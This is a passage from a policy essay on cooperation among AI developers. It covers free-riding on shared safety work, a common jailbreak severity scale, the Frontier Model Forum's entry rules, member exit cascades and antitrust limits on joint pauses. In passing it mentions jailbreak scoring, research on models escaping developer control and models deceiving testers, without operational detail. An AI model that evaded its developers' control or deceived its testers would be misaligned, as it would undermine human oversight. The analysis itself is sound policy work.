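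Two numbers in the six-developer example change. The writer's own gain is much larger, because a cheap copy of Anthropic's model also takes customers from OpenAI, so OpenAI benefits directly if Anthropic blocks the copier. If that gain is 12 instead of 2, sharing in an open pool yields 17 and silence yields 15, so sharing is the better choice even without a rule about who may read the pool. The writer also probably loses little by helping a rival, since a warning about suspicious accounts doesn't help the rival build a better product.

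The case is encouraging but limited evidence about safety groups. Copied models may lack the original's safeguards, so blocking them has some safety value. But the companies are also protecting their revenue, and they might not make the same effort against a danger that threatened only the public. Only OpenAI confirmed the arrangement, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. A strong private return got the companies to start sharing, but according to Hindustan Times, the sharing remained limited because they were unsure what competition law allowed.

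### A common scale for jailbreaks

The Forum's jailbreak rating framework of autumn 2026 offers members another kind of private benefit. A shared scale is useful to a company only if other companies use it too, so a member that helps its competitors adopt the scale also makes it more useful for itself.

The framework scores a jailbreak from zero to three on four measures, two of severity and two of likelihood, and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware, added capability matters most. A jailbreak that gets a model to help flood a website with traffic would normally score zero for capability, because attackers can already buy that service.

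The baseline changes as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrated this in its own earlier draft scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

Anthropic published that draft in early July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Anthropic wrote that there was no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and that having one would let developers and governments discuss the risks in consistent terms. The draft's four measures are nearly the same as those the Forum released a few months later. The Forum's announcement doesn't credit the draft, but the measures are so similar that the Forum's members probably worked from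 it. If so, Anthropic contributed first, which is roughly the strategy that follows from Gal-Or and Ghose's model.

A company has several reasons to help develop a shared scale for scoring jailbreaks. It receives more jailbreak reports than it can deal with at once, and a scale helps it decide which to fix first. The scale also lets it compare its findings with those of other companies. A company that stays away lets its competitors decide how serious its weaknesses will look, which is probably a strong reason to send someone competent. The work is fairly safe to share because a scoring method doesn't reveal how to carry out any particular jailbreak.

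However, agreeing on a scale is easier than using it honestly. A company that rates its own model's jailbreaks has an interest in low scores, and none of the five executives whom the Frontier Model Forum quoted promised to publish any ratings. The Forum itself advises against relying on version 1.0 for now, so no member has yet had to accept an embarrassing result. The framework is good evidence that rivals will build a common measure, but it doesn't show whether they will let others use it to measure them.

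### Work that pays no member in particular

Companies will do some safety work without a group because it improves their products. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of hallucinations, the false claims that chatbots present as fact. Hallucinations put customers off, so a company that solved them would gain a large advantage over its competitors. Companies therefore have a strong reason to work on the problem, but almost no reason to share their methods with each other.

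By contrast, a company can't easily sell research on rare catastrophes, such as work on how a future model might escape its developers' control. The disaster may never happen, and customers can't see that it has become less likely. Trout adds that exploratory research has high upfront costs and that its results spread easily to competitors, which are the standard economic reasons to expect companies to do too little of it. The same reasoning probably applies to reports of a company's own near misses, which take time to write and may embarrass the company.

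Trout's evidence that developers neglect this work is suggestive but not conclusive. He cites news reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband its team studying how to control superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. A smaller share gave the stronger answer when the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which fits Trout's view that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. But these opinions about priorities don't show what companies spend. Trout also works for an insurer of AI risks and argues for compulsory insurance, although his employer didn't fund the research.

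When a group takes on work that doesn't benefit its individual members, it may drift towards work that does. Judging by their titles, the Frontier Model Forum's briefs and technical reports mostly offer common measures and vocabulary, and none describes a failure at a particular member. Members may exchange reports of such failures privately under their March 2025 agreement. The published work is useful, but it is also what the six-developer example would lead us to expect, because it takes members little effort and reveals little.

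Members can also pay outsiders to do the work. The Frontier Model Forum had allocated more than $10 million in funding by June 2026, according to its director's testimony to Congress. Paying outsiders avoids part of the problem, since a company can contribute money without giving up its scarcest specialists, and a forum can make payment a condition of membership. Members can still free-ride by arguing for a small budget. American AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure, so $10 million over almost three years is very little for a public good that all of them say they want.

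A founder can find out early whether members would gain from the work by asking each prospective member what it would do with the finished product. If a company can name a team that would use it, that team has a reason to help make it. If every company answers only that the work would be good for the field, the group should plan from the start to pay for it.

### Would fear of a shared disaster be enough?

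One could object that this underestimates how much the largest developers have in common. There are only a handful of them, and a catastrophe at one could bring public anger and harsh regulation on the rest, which would give each a large private stake in its rivals' safety. By Olson's reasoning, a small group of large companies with so much to lose should free-ride very little.

The nuclear industry gives this some support. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American plant owners realised that the public would judge them all by the worst operator, and they set up an institute to police one another. Trout treats this as an unusually successful case of self-regulation. But the owners cooperated only after an accident, and a federal regulator backed them. They also mostly sold electricity in separate areas, so they didn't lose customers by helping one another.

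A shared reputation gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to hide one another's faults. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did.

Askell and colleagues reply that a shared loss is only one of five things that affect whether companies cooperate. The others are how much a company trusts its rivals to do their part, how much everyone gains if they all cooperate, how much a company loses if it cooperates alone, and how much it gains if only the others cooperate. The risk of a common disaster makes it worse for everyone to neglect safety, but it does little to reduce the temptation to get ahead while the others are being careful. That temptation is strongest when the leading companies are close together and being first is valuable.

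The six-developer example shows how weak fear of a disaster can be as a reason to share. Suppose that in the open pool, silence from all six leads to a disaster that causes each company a further loss, and that a single report would prevent it. A company still loses 8 by writing that report. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the other five will all share and a 50% chance that none will, sharing is worthwhile only if its loss from the disaster would be more than 16. If it is 90% sure that the others will share, that loss would have to be more than 80, because somebody else will probably prevent the disaster. Askell and colleagues generally think that trust helps cooperation, but they recognise an exception when each company does best by doing the opposite of the others. In that case, more trust gives each company less reason to contribute.

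Companies may also underrate the disaster itself. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a catastrophe that costs society ten times the company's value costs the company no more than one that just bankrupts it. Trout adds that many developers are start-ups burning through investors' money, and falling behind this year feels more threatening to them than a rare accident later. Askell and colleagues warn that if AI progress is very fast, companies may have few later chances to reward or punish one another for what they do now.

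The objection is still partly right. It is a good reason to expect more from six large developers than from 280 assorted organisations, and it suggests that helping whichever company has the weakest safeguards is a promising task. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the case for this. Attackers can choose which model to use, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest capable model within their reach. The researchers ran the same attacks on four frontier models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest and none against the two strongest. Some of that gap may exist because developers disagree about how much protection a model needs, or because they don't all belong to a common forum. But if fear of a shared disaster were already a strong enough motive, the companies with the best safeguards would have had good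 reason to help close the gap.

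## Deciding who may join and preparing for members who leave

Who should belong to a group depends partly on its work. A small, closed group suits companies that warn one another about unfixed jailbreaks, because they want few people to see the warnings. A large, open group suits work on guidance for labelling AI-made video, because it involves little confidential information and needs the broadcasters and campaigners affected by the labels. Both kinds of group have drawbacks.

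Delegates build trust more easily in a small group. Six members form 15 pairs, so every delegate can get to know every other. The roughly 140 organisations in the Partnership on AI form 9,730 pairs, most of which will never deal with each other. A leak is also easier to trace among six companies than among 140, so each company has more reason to be careful.

Small groups also agree faster. If each member has a 95% chance of accepting a draft as it stands, a group of six will accept it unanimously 74% of the time, but for a group of 140 the chance is below one in a thousand. A large group therefore has to vote, settle for vague wording or let its staff write the text. VentureBeat (2020) reported that the Partnership's staff produced its policy papers and that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed. The Frontier Model Forum published its first brief three months after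 its launch, while the Partnership took about two years to start its first working groups.

A large group has the better claim to legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept its right to recommend how an industry should behave, because the industry's critics and customers can at least attend its meetings. Coverage, the share of the most capable models whose developers take part, has little to do with size. Six frontier developers cover more of these models than 130 organisations that build none. But neither the Forum nor the Partnership appears to include xAI.

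### The Frontier Model Forum's entry rules

The Frontier Model Forum set out its three membership criteria in full in 2024. The first requires applicants to give evidence that they have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. This selects for companies with relevant information to share and models to protect. It also excludes universities, auditors and campaign groups, even those with relevant expertise.

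The applicant also needs a track record of safety. It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must support outside research and testing, and show that it reviews each model's safety throughout its life and that a review can delay or suspend a release. These requirements screen out companies that dispute the dangers, so the specialists don't spend their meetings arguing about whether the risks exist. But they may also exclude the developers with the weakest safeguards, whose models attackers are most likely to choose.

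Finally, the applicant must intend to contribute. In 2024 that meant committing to take part in workshops and other activities and to fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. This should discourage companies that only want to be listed as members. But the criterion that bears most directly on engagement is also the hardest to apply, because the Forum can't check a promise to attend before it admits a company, as it can a published safety policy.

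The Forum has relaxed its definition of a frontier model. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founding announcement, defined it as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, that would admit only a company whose model was about to surpass all others. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now defines it as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. An applicant in December 2026 would have to beat the best model already in wide use in December 2025, so a company can be most of a year behind the leaders and still qualify. The Forum chose a broad definition to bring in more companies that could contribute.

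Its published criteria don't specify what happens to a member that falls further behind. They also don't specify who decides on applications. If the board does, the members' representatives are judging whether their own competitors may join.

### Why strict clubs stay small

The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski developed the standard theory of such entry rules in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006). They treat a voluntary programme as a club. A factory that joins accepts costs the law doesn't impose, such as extra pollution controls, and in return may use the club's name. Customers and regulators can't easily inspect the factory themselves, so the name gives them useful information. The reputation is a club good because companies outside can't claim it, unlike the cleaner air, which is a public good.

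Strict membership rules make a group's name more valuable, because only companies that have met demanding requirements can use it. They also make the group harder to join, so fewer companies do, and hardly anyone will recognise the name of a very strict group with three members. Relaxing the rules brings in more companies but makes the name less valuable, and if the rules are lenient enough, members gain nothing from using it.

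Prakash and Potoski also stress enforcement. Without audits, publicity or penalties, a company can join for the reputation and skip the work, as some chemical companies did in the early years of their industry's Responsible Care programme. Their main case was ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that requires outside audits. They found that certified American factories spent less time in breach of air pollution law than similar uncertified ones.

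The Forum only partly fits this theory. Its entry rules are fairly strict and it has stayed small, as the theory would predict. However, few customers choose a chatbot because its developer belongs to the Forum, so the main club good it offers members is probably information. Strict entry also helps members share information, since a company will describe its weaknesses more freely if every reader has passed the same test. The published criteria cover only admission, though, so a company that lets its standards slip after joining may face no further check.

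### The complaint about a leaders' club

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to the whole arrangement. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, a Cohere essay of 13 September 2026, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. He argues that a few dominant companies are using fear to win relief from competition rules and would then dictate terms to everyone else, which he calls a cartel.

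Gomez relies on two precedents. In 1975 the US financial regulator gave official status to three credit-rating firms without publishing how another firm could earn it. The three firms took money from the companies whose bonds they rated, and later gave top marks to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 carmakers in Europe lobbied for an exemption from competition law, arguing that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced cars because cars were complex and safety-critical.

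The rating firms are a good warning about hidden entry criteria and about assessors who depend on the companies they assess. His account simplifies the history a little. He notes that there were still only three firms 25 years later, but the regulator had recognised others in between, and mergers brought the number back down. More importantly, financial rules required investors to use these ratings, whereas a company can ignore a Forum brief. The warning applies more strongly to the planned Standards Authority, since governments or insurers might come to rely on its standards.

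A rule can also favour large companies without anyone intending it. A recommended set of tests that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with annual sales of $10 billion, but 5% at one with sales of $100 million. The larger company's specialists may sincerely think the tests are cheap.

Cohere competes with the companies that Gomez criticises, so he has his own commercial reasons for wanting them kept out of rule-making. But he doesn't oppose all joint efforts. Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, report his view that solutions will come from the public and government in consultation with industry. Cohere's signature on the government-backed Paris call is consistent with that view.

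The leading developers have answered only indirectly. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, defended the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind by arguing that joint action helps put safety first during a race for more powerful models, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. He gave no details of the discussions. His argument is a reason for rivals to cooperate, but it doesn't give a smaller developer a reason to accept the result.

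Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) discusses a common framework for setting standards that AI executives proposed to the G7 governments that summer. It recommends that the governments accept the offer, provided that government and civil society join the process and the resulting standards are enforceable. This would address much of Gomez's complaint, but it would also make a voluntary group more like a regulator.

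A group that wants to stay voluntary can separate its confidential exchange from its public guidance. Members might keep reports of unfixed weaknesses to themselves but invite smaller developers to comment on any draft guidance those developers are likely to have to follow, and publish a reason for each major comment they reject. Gomez might still object, but he could respond to specific drafts and reasons.

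### Ten years of the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI shows how open membership can change a group's makeup. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, according to its *Progress Through Partnership*. Its first working groups, in 2018, covered fairness, safety-critical AI, labour and the economy, and wider effects on society. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups.

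The Partnership lost two notable members that year. One was Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, which had joined in 2018 as the first Chinese member. Baidu left as relations between the United States and China were worsening, though the membership fee may also have mattered. The Partnership's 2025 list of partners includes Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, but no Chinese developer to replace Baidu.

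The digital rights organisation Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year. In its resignation letter, it wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership, and that the Partnership had not changed its member companies' attitude or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition, and didn't expect the Partnership ever to support one because its members' views were so far apart.

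Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied through VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the Partnership had run programmes for only two years. As evidence of progress, she cited Facebook and Microsoft taking part in the Partnership's contest to detect deepfakes. She also cited work on fairness and transparency, but declined to name the companies involved. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect. Its members included Amazon and Microsoft, which were leading sellers of the technology, and groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had campaigned for bans, so it is hard to see what position they could all have shared.

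Later events support both sides a little. In 2022 Google DeepMind adopted the Partnership on AI's recommendations on the treatment of workers who prepare data. By 2024, 16 organisations, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, had reported on how they applied the Partnership's framework for AI-generated media. The Partnership picked these examples for its anniversary, so they are probably among its best. They suggest Lyons was right to ask for patience, but none is the kind of ban Access Now wanted.

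The Partnership on AI survived Access Now's exit and now has more than 140 partners in 17 countries, according to its announcement of ten new ones. The newcomers include the Canadian research centre Mila and the child protection charity Thorn, but no frontier developer. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members in 2020 but are not on the 2025 list, which still includes the ACLU. It is unclear when or why the three left. The large technology companies stayed, and corporate money made up 53% of revenue in the Partnership's 2025 accounts, with philanthropy providing the rest.

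The Partnership's programme is broad. In 2025 it published work on detecting failures in AI agents, on collecting demographic data and on how developers document their models' effects. Its plan for 2027 to 2031 concentrates on trust, human connection and shared prosperity. It is also launching a public tracker where organisations report their actions, and an annual assessment of whether those actions produce results. A developer can take part in all of this without revealing much to its competitors, which may be one reason so many have stayed.

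Open groups are also useful as places to start narrower ones. Conversations between members at the Partnership's 2019 meeting led to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a technical standard for recording where an image or video came from. A founder who needs six committed companies might look for them in an existing large group.

### How one departure can empty a group

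A group of 140 can lose a member without most of the others noticing, but in a group of six, a company may stay only as long as enough of its competitors do. Suppose A will stay only while at least five others remain, B needs four others, C three, D two, and E and F one each. At first all six stay, because each has five others.

If F leaves, A has only four other members, so it leaves too. B then has three others and leaves. C, left with two others, leaves next, followed by D, left with one, and E ends up alone. F was one of the two least demanding members, so the secretariat may not have worried much about it. If A had left first, nobody would have followed.

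| First to leave | Who follows | Members remaining |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody | 5 |
| B | A | 4 |
| C | A, then B | 3 |
| D | A, then B, then C | 2 |
| E or F | All the rest, in turn | 0 |

If all six members instead need three others, F's departure causes no further exits, because each remaining member still has four. Yet these members need slightly more others on average than members of the group that collapsed, who needed 2.7. The first group collapsed because its members' requirements were spread so evenly that each exit was just enough to push out the next company. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made the same point about crowds in 1978, using people who would join a riot only after a certain number of others had. The second group would still collapse after a third exit, because the three remaining members would have only two others each.

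A small change can stop the collapse. If someone persuades A to stay with four other members instead of five, only F leaves. Companies are unlikely to announce their true requirements for staying, and some may not know them. But a secretariat can ask each member privately whose departure would make its own membership hard to defend. Members usually care more about who is in the group than about how many, so they will probably name specific companies.

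### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Departures from the Net-Zero Banking Alliance partly resemble this example. The alliance was a voluntary climate group, backed by the United Nations, whose banks promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero emissions by 2050. It started with 43 banks in 2021 and had nearly 150 at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). ESG Dive (2025), a trade news site, reports most of what happened next.

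| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Goldman Sachs leaves, followed by Wells Fargo, Bank of America and Citigroup |
| 2–7 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase leave |
| Late January 2025 | Canada's six largest banks leave |
| April 2025 | Members loosen the climate rules; Triodos Bank leaves the same day |
| July–August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
| 27 August 2025 | The steering group pauses all activities and calls a vote on ending membership |
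| 3 October 2025 | Members vote to close the alliance |

The American banks gave no explicit reason for leaving. Republican officials in several states had investigated all six, and some politicians alleged that membership breached competition law. The same kind of legal risk had helped to close an advertisers' alliance in 2024. Donald Trump had also just won the presidential election. After the banks left, the attorney general of Texas ended his investigation of four of them, ESG Dive reported. The six banks faced the same pressure at the same time, so they might have left even if none had been watching the others.

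Barclays's exit is much better evidence that exits spread. The Independent reported its explanation that, after most of the global banks had left, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition". The alliance still had 120 members, about four-fifths of its peak, when Holder covered its change of rules in April in *Net Zero Banking Alliance votes 'overwhelmingly' to loosen requirements*. Barclays evidently cared more about whether banks like itself remained than about the total number of members.

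The Net Zero Banking Alliance's concessions didn't save it. In 2022, several American banks reportedly threatened to leave over stricter enforcement. According to GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*, the alliance then made clear that it would impose no extra requirements. In April 2025, members dropped the strict requirement to aim for 1.5°C of warming and settled for "well below" 2°C while striving for 1.5°C. A spokesperson explained to Argus that industries and regions were moving towards net zero at different speeds.

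The alliance lost one of its most committed members as soon as it loosened its rules. Triodos Bank, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, had stayed in 2024 because it thought it could still influence the other members. In 2025 it voted against the new rules, lost the vote and left. HSBC, Barclays and UBS then left despite the looser rules. Some of the other members might have left sooner under the old rules, but lighter duties couldn't do much for a bank whose problem was being listed as a member.

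Share prices give a rough idea of what membership in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance was worth to banks. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem, in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, found that founding members' shares fell by an average of 2% when they joined, which suggests that investors expected the banks to keep their promises and lose money by doing so. Later signings and exits had no significant effect, which they link to the alliance's weakening rules. Hartanto et al. studied 102 listed banks and likewise found no meaningful average change in the share prices of those that left. On several exit dates, however, the shares of banks that stayed fell. If investors sell shares in the companies that remain, each departure gives those companies another reason to leave.

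The alliance's guidance on setting climate targets is still public, and UNEP FI, the UN body that hosted the alliance, counts more than 500 targets that banks set with the help of its resources. Most of the American banks that left also kept their own climate goals. But banks lost the forum where they could revise the guidance together and press one another to follow it.

Other groups of financial companies have lost members and carried on. In one of them, ORX, banks pool data on their losses from fraud, errors and similar failures. Among the retail banks that *An internal fraud model for operational losses in retail banking* (2020) tracked, 39 were members at the end of 2008. Four left and ten joined during 2009, in the middle of a financial crisis. Banks that leave ORX lose data they can't easily get elsewhere, whereas those that left the climate alliance could still read the guidance.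 But politicians weren't attacking ORX, so the comparison doesn't prove that the data kept the group going.

An AI group that shares useful warnings is more like ORX in this respect. But all six companies that have joined the Frontier Model Forum are American. If the US government opposed the Forum, they would all come under pressure at once, without even the few months' delay between the American and European banks.

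### Notice, terms and what leavers keep

Members should agree on exit terms before anyone wants to leave, while no company knows whether it will leave or stay.

A notice period of, say, six months gives the other members time to react, but it won't stop a collapse by itself. In the six-member example, A can give notice as soon as it hears about F's, and all six companies could be gone six months later. But if the secretariat uses F's notice period to recruit one suitable company, A will still have five others and no reason to leave. F could help by telling the secretariat a few weeks before it tells the other members.

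A notice period also lets a departing company keep reading its competitors' confidential reports. One solution is to end its access to new reports on the day it gives notice, but require it to keep paying fees until it leaves and to finish its drafts by then.

Fixed terms give more protection if they expire at different times. If the Forum's three-year minimum applied to its founders from the start, all four became free to leave in July 2026, while Amazon and Meta are committed until May 2027. A group with six members on three-year terms could instead have two terms end each year, so that four companies are always committed when the other two decide whether to stay. Fixed terms mainly protect the budget, because a company that wants to leave can pay until its term ends and send nobody to the meetings. Very long terms may also deter companies from joining.

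A group could also let members step back without leaving. BlackRock, for example, moved its membership of another climate group, Climate Action 100+, to a smaller international arm. In an AI group, a member who steps back might become an observer, who pays less, comments on drafts and receives no confidential reports. Observer status could also tempt members who would otherwise have stayed fully involved, so the group might limit it to a year.

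A company that leaves can keep published guidance, since everyone already has it. The group should get lasting permission to use whatever its members contribute. Otherwise a departing company could withdraw its test questions and ruin a benchmark that the others rely on. The company should return or delete confidential files and stay bound to secrecy, although its engineers will still remember what they have read.

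Former members should normally stop receiving the group's warnings, just as they lose other benefits reserved for members. But if the remaining members learn of a dangerous flaw in a former member's model, withholding the warning would also put that company's users and the public at risk. The rules could allow an exception for serious flaws in a former member's own products, and the same exception could cover developers that never joined.

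## Making sure rivals may lawfully talk

Specialists from rival companies can share a warning or agree on a test only if their employers' lawyers let them. The lawyers will worry about competition law (antitrust in the United States), which limits what competitors may agree on and tell one another. Most of what existing safety groups do is probably lawful, but an agreement to slow AI development may well be unlawful.

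### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They also require an agreement between at least two parties, though it can be informal and unwritten.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts usually judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways. They treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal *per se* (in themselves), and the companies normally lose once someone proves that they agreed, however good their reasons were. For most other agreements, courts use the "rule of reason" and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. A working group's lawyers want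 to keep it well away from the per se category, because under the rule of reason the group can at least argue that its benefits outweigh the harm.

Safety is a weaker defence than one might expect. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because a defendant can't justify restraining competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An AI group can argue that shared tests help each company sell a better product, which is a benefit to competition. It would struggle to defend itself by arguing that competition makes developers careless and that they should therefore compete less, which is close to the main argument for slowing down together.

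The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all bring antitrust cases. A private party that wins can normally collect three times its losses. So even if a group has reassured the federal government, it may still be sued by a competitor or by a state attorney general, like those who investigated the American banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance.

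European Union law is similar in outline. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements, and looser coordination, that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It makes an exception for those that bring technical progress if customers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions go no further than necessary and enough competition remains. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts some joint research, but competitors can use it only if their combined market share is 25% or less. The leading AI developers together would exceed that in many markets, so they would have to show that each project meets the conditions for the Article 101 exception. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

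### Which activities are risky

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, reviews the ways AI developers might cooperate. He doesn't score them, so the ratings below are approximate.

| Activity | Legal risk in the US | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods, or testing each other's models | Low | This is research, and a court would probably weigh it and approve |
| Reports of vulnerabilities and incidents | Low | The same, if the reports leave out prices, customers and release dates |
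| Technical standards | Low to moderate | The rule of reason applies, but a standard can shut out a competitor |
| Access to each other's unreleased models | Moderate | A rival may work out what is coming and when |
| One company pausing on its own | Low | There is no agreement |
| Pausing when a shared auditor gives the word | High | One company's failed test stops another company's work |
| A contract to delay releases or pause together | Very high | It restricts output, which is usually illegal per se |
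| Dividing up customers or fields, or setting a minimum price to pay for safety | Very high | These are market allocation and price-fixing |
| Pausing because a law requires it | None | Obeying a legal requirement doesn't violate antitrust law |

Sharing vulnerability reports carries little legal risk because the reports help a competitor protect its model rather than set prices. But an engineer who reports a flaw may also mention that the fix will delay next month's launch. Competitors who know each other's launch dates can compete a little less hard even without an agreement, which is why courts are suspicious of such exchanges.

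Standards are harder to judge. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. For example, the American Gas Association used to give gas appliances a seal of approval. The manufacturer Radiant Burners alleged that the association had refused its burner a seal without objective tests, and that gas companies then wouldn't supply gas for it. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the company's lawsuit go ahead. A group that publishes a test and lets anyone use it faces much less legal risk than one whose members agree not to deal with companies that fail.

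The joint pauses in the table come from a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and on similar models. The other developers would hear about the failure and stop similar work too. They would all investigate, add safeguards and resume only when they met certain safety thresholds.

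Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on what makes the other developers stop when one developer's model fails. If each decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement, and courts have held that companies may watch one another and act alike. If they sign a contract to stop, the contract looks like an ordinary restriction of output. If each signs a separate agreement with the same auditor, promising to stop when another's model fails, a court may still treat the separate contracts as one agreement between the developers.

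Felstead sees an argument for weighing the auditor version instead of condemning it outright. Sports teams have to agree on rules to have a match to sell, and courts judge such agreements under the rule of reason. An independent auditor with objective tests would make the comparison more convincing. The analogy still seems rather weak, because a developer, unlike a sports team, can sell a chatbot without its competitors' help.

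Some companies' public statements fall between a company's own decision and an agreement with rivals. Anthropic has written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to an essay in Lawfare. That announcement alone isn't an agreement, but if a competitor publicly accepted and both then stopped, a plaintiff could argue that they had made one. OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could stop on its own, but Felstead points out that it could hardly assist the project without the other company's consent.

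### How legal doubt weakens lawful work

A company's lawyer will get some of the blame if a meeting leads to an investigation, but little credit if it prevents an accident. When the law is unclear, the lawyer's safest course is to attend every meeting, take legally doubtful items off the agenda and review each draft. The specialists then learn less that is useful to them, and the busiest stop coming.

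Each company's legal review adds another chance of delay, just as each member adds another chance of an objection to the draft. If each of six companies independently has a 90% chance of clearing a draft within two weeks, nearly half of the group's drafts will take longer than that.

Fear of a lawsuit can also keep companies out of an exchange that would otherwise benefit them. In the six-developer example, each company gained 7 when all of them shared reports in a pool that only contributors could read. If each company counts the legal risk as a loss of more than 7, they all do better without the pool, even if a court would eventually have approved it. a16z's *Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026) similarly argues that an investigation can be extremely expensive for a company even when its conduct is lawful, and that unclear rules hurt small companies most. a16z invests in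 start-ups and so has an interest in this argument, but a company with two lawyers is clearly worse placed to deal with unclear rules than one with 200.

There is little direct evidence that antitrust worries have deterred AI developers from cooperating. Lawfare argued in March 2026 that perceived risk alone can deter cautious companies. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, the harm is hard to see because it consists of projects that companies narrow, delay or abandon. Its example is the 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already public. Antitrust worries may explain that limit, but so may a wish to keep unreleased products secret. The limited sharing of information about copied models through the Frontier Model Forum is better evidence, because Hindustan Times reported that the companies were unsure what the law allowed.

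### The advertisers' alliance that closed in two days

A lawsuit can harm a voluntary group before any court has ruled, as happened to the Global Alliance for Responsible Media. The World Federation of Advertisers set it up in 2019 so that advertisers, agencies and online platforms could agree on definitions of harmful content. Brands used the definitions to avoid advertising next to such content.

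On 6 August 2024, X (formerly Twitter) sued the federation and several of its members in Texas. X accused them of using the alliance to organise a boycott after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Two days later, the federation told its members it was closing the alliance. It denied wrongdoing but said the allegations had drained its resources.

X later dropped Unilever from the case and added other companies, including Lego, Nestlé and Shell. In March 2026 a federal judge in Texas reportedly dismissed the suit because X hadn't shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers. The alliance had shut down about 19 months earlier, and the ruling doesn't bring it back even if it stands. The companies also had to pay lawyers to defend the case.

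A shared definition of harmful content is similar to a shared scale for jailbreaks, and X complained mainly about what members allegedly did together after they had the definitions. AI developers don't usually buy from one another, so they have less opportunity to boycott anyone. But they could face the same accusation if they jointly refused to work with a cloud provider or testing company they considered unsafe.

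The case is also a warning about legal costs, since long antitrust litigation could use up a year's revenue at a group the size of the Frontier Model Forum. A founder should decide early who would pay for the group's defence. Otherwise, the convenor may have to close the group even if its members did nothing illegal.

### The law in December 2026

Companies in the United States have less official guidance than they had two years ago. From 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included "safety zones" for projects that the agencies would not normally challenge, such as those whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. A research project could also qualify if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Two AI developers might have met the research test, but a forum that includes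 most of the leading developers probably couldn't have.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without offering a replacement, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained. The agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, according to ProMarket, and received comments on AI safety that spring. No replacement appears to have followed, and several of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November.

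The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts private companies from antitrust law when they share signs of a cyberattack, share defensive measures or help each other against cybersecurity threats. The exemption would easily cover a report that attackers are breaking into developers' servers, but probably not a report that a model deceived its testers, because that report isn't about an attack on a computer system.

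The 2015 act is also temporary. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025, then revived it and extended it in stages to 30 September 2026. It is unclear whether Congress renewed it after that. A group that relies on the act's exemption should have its lawyers confirm that the exemption is in force before members send anything new.

Companies have other options under existing law:

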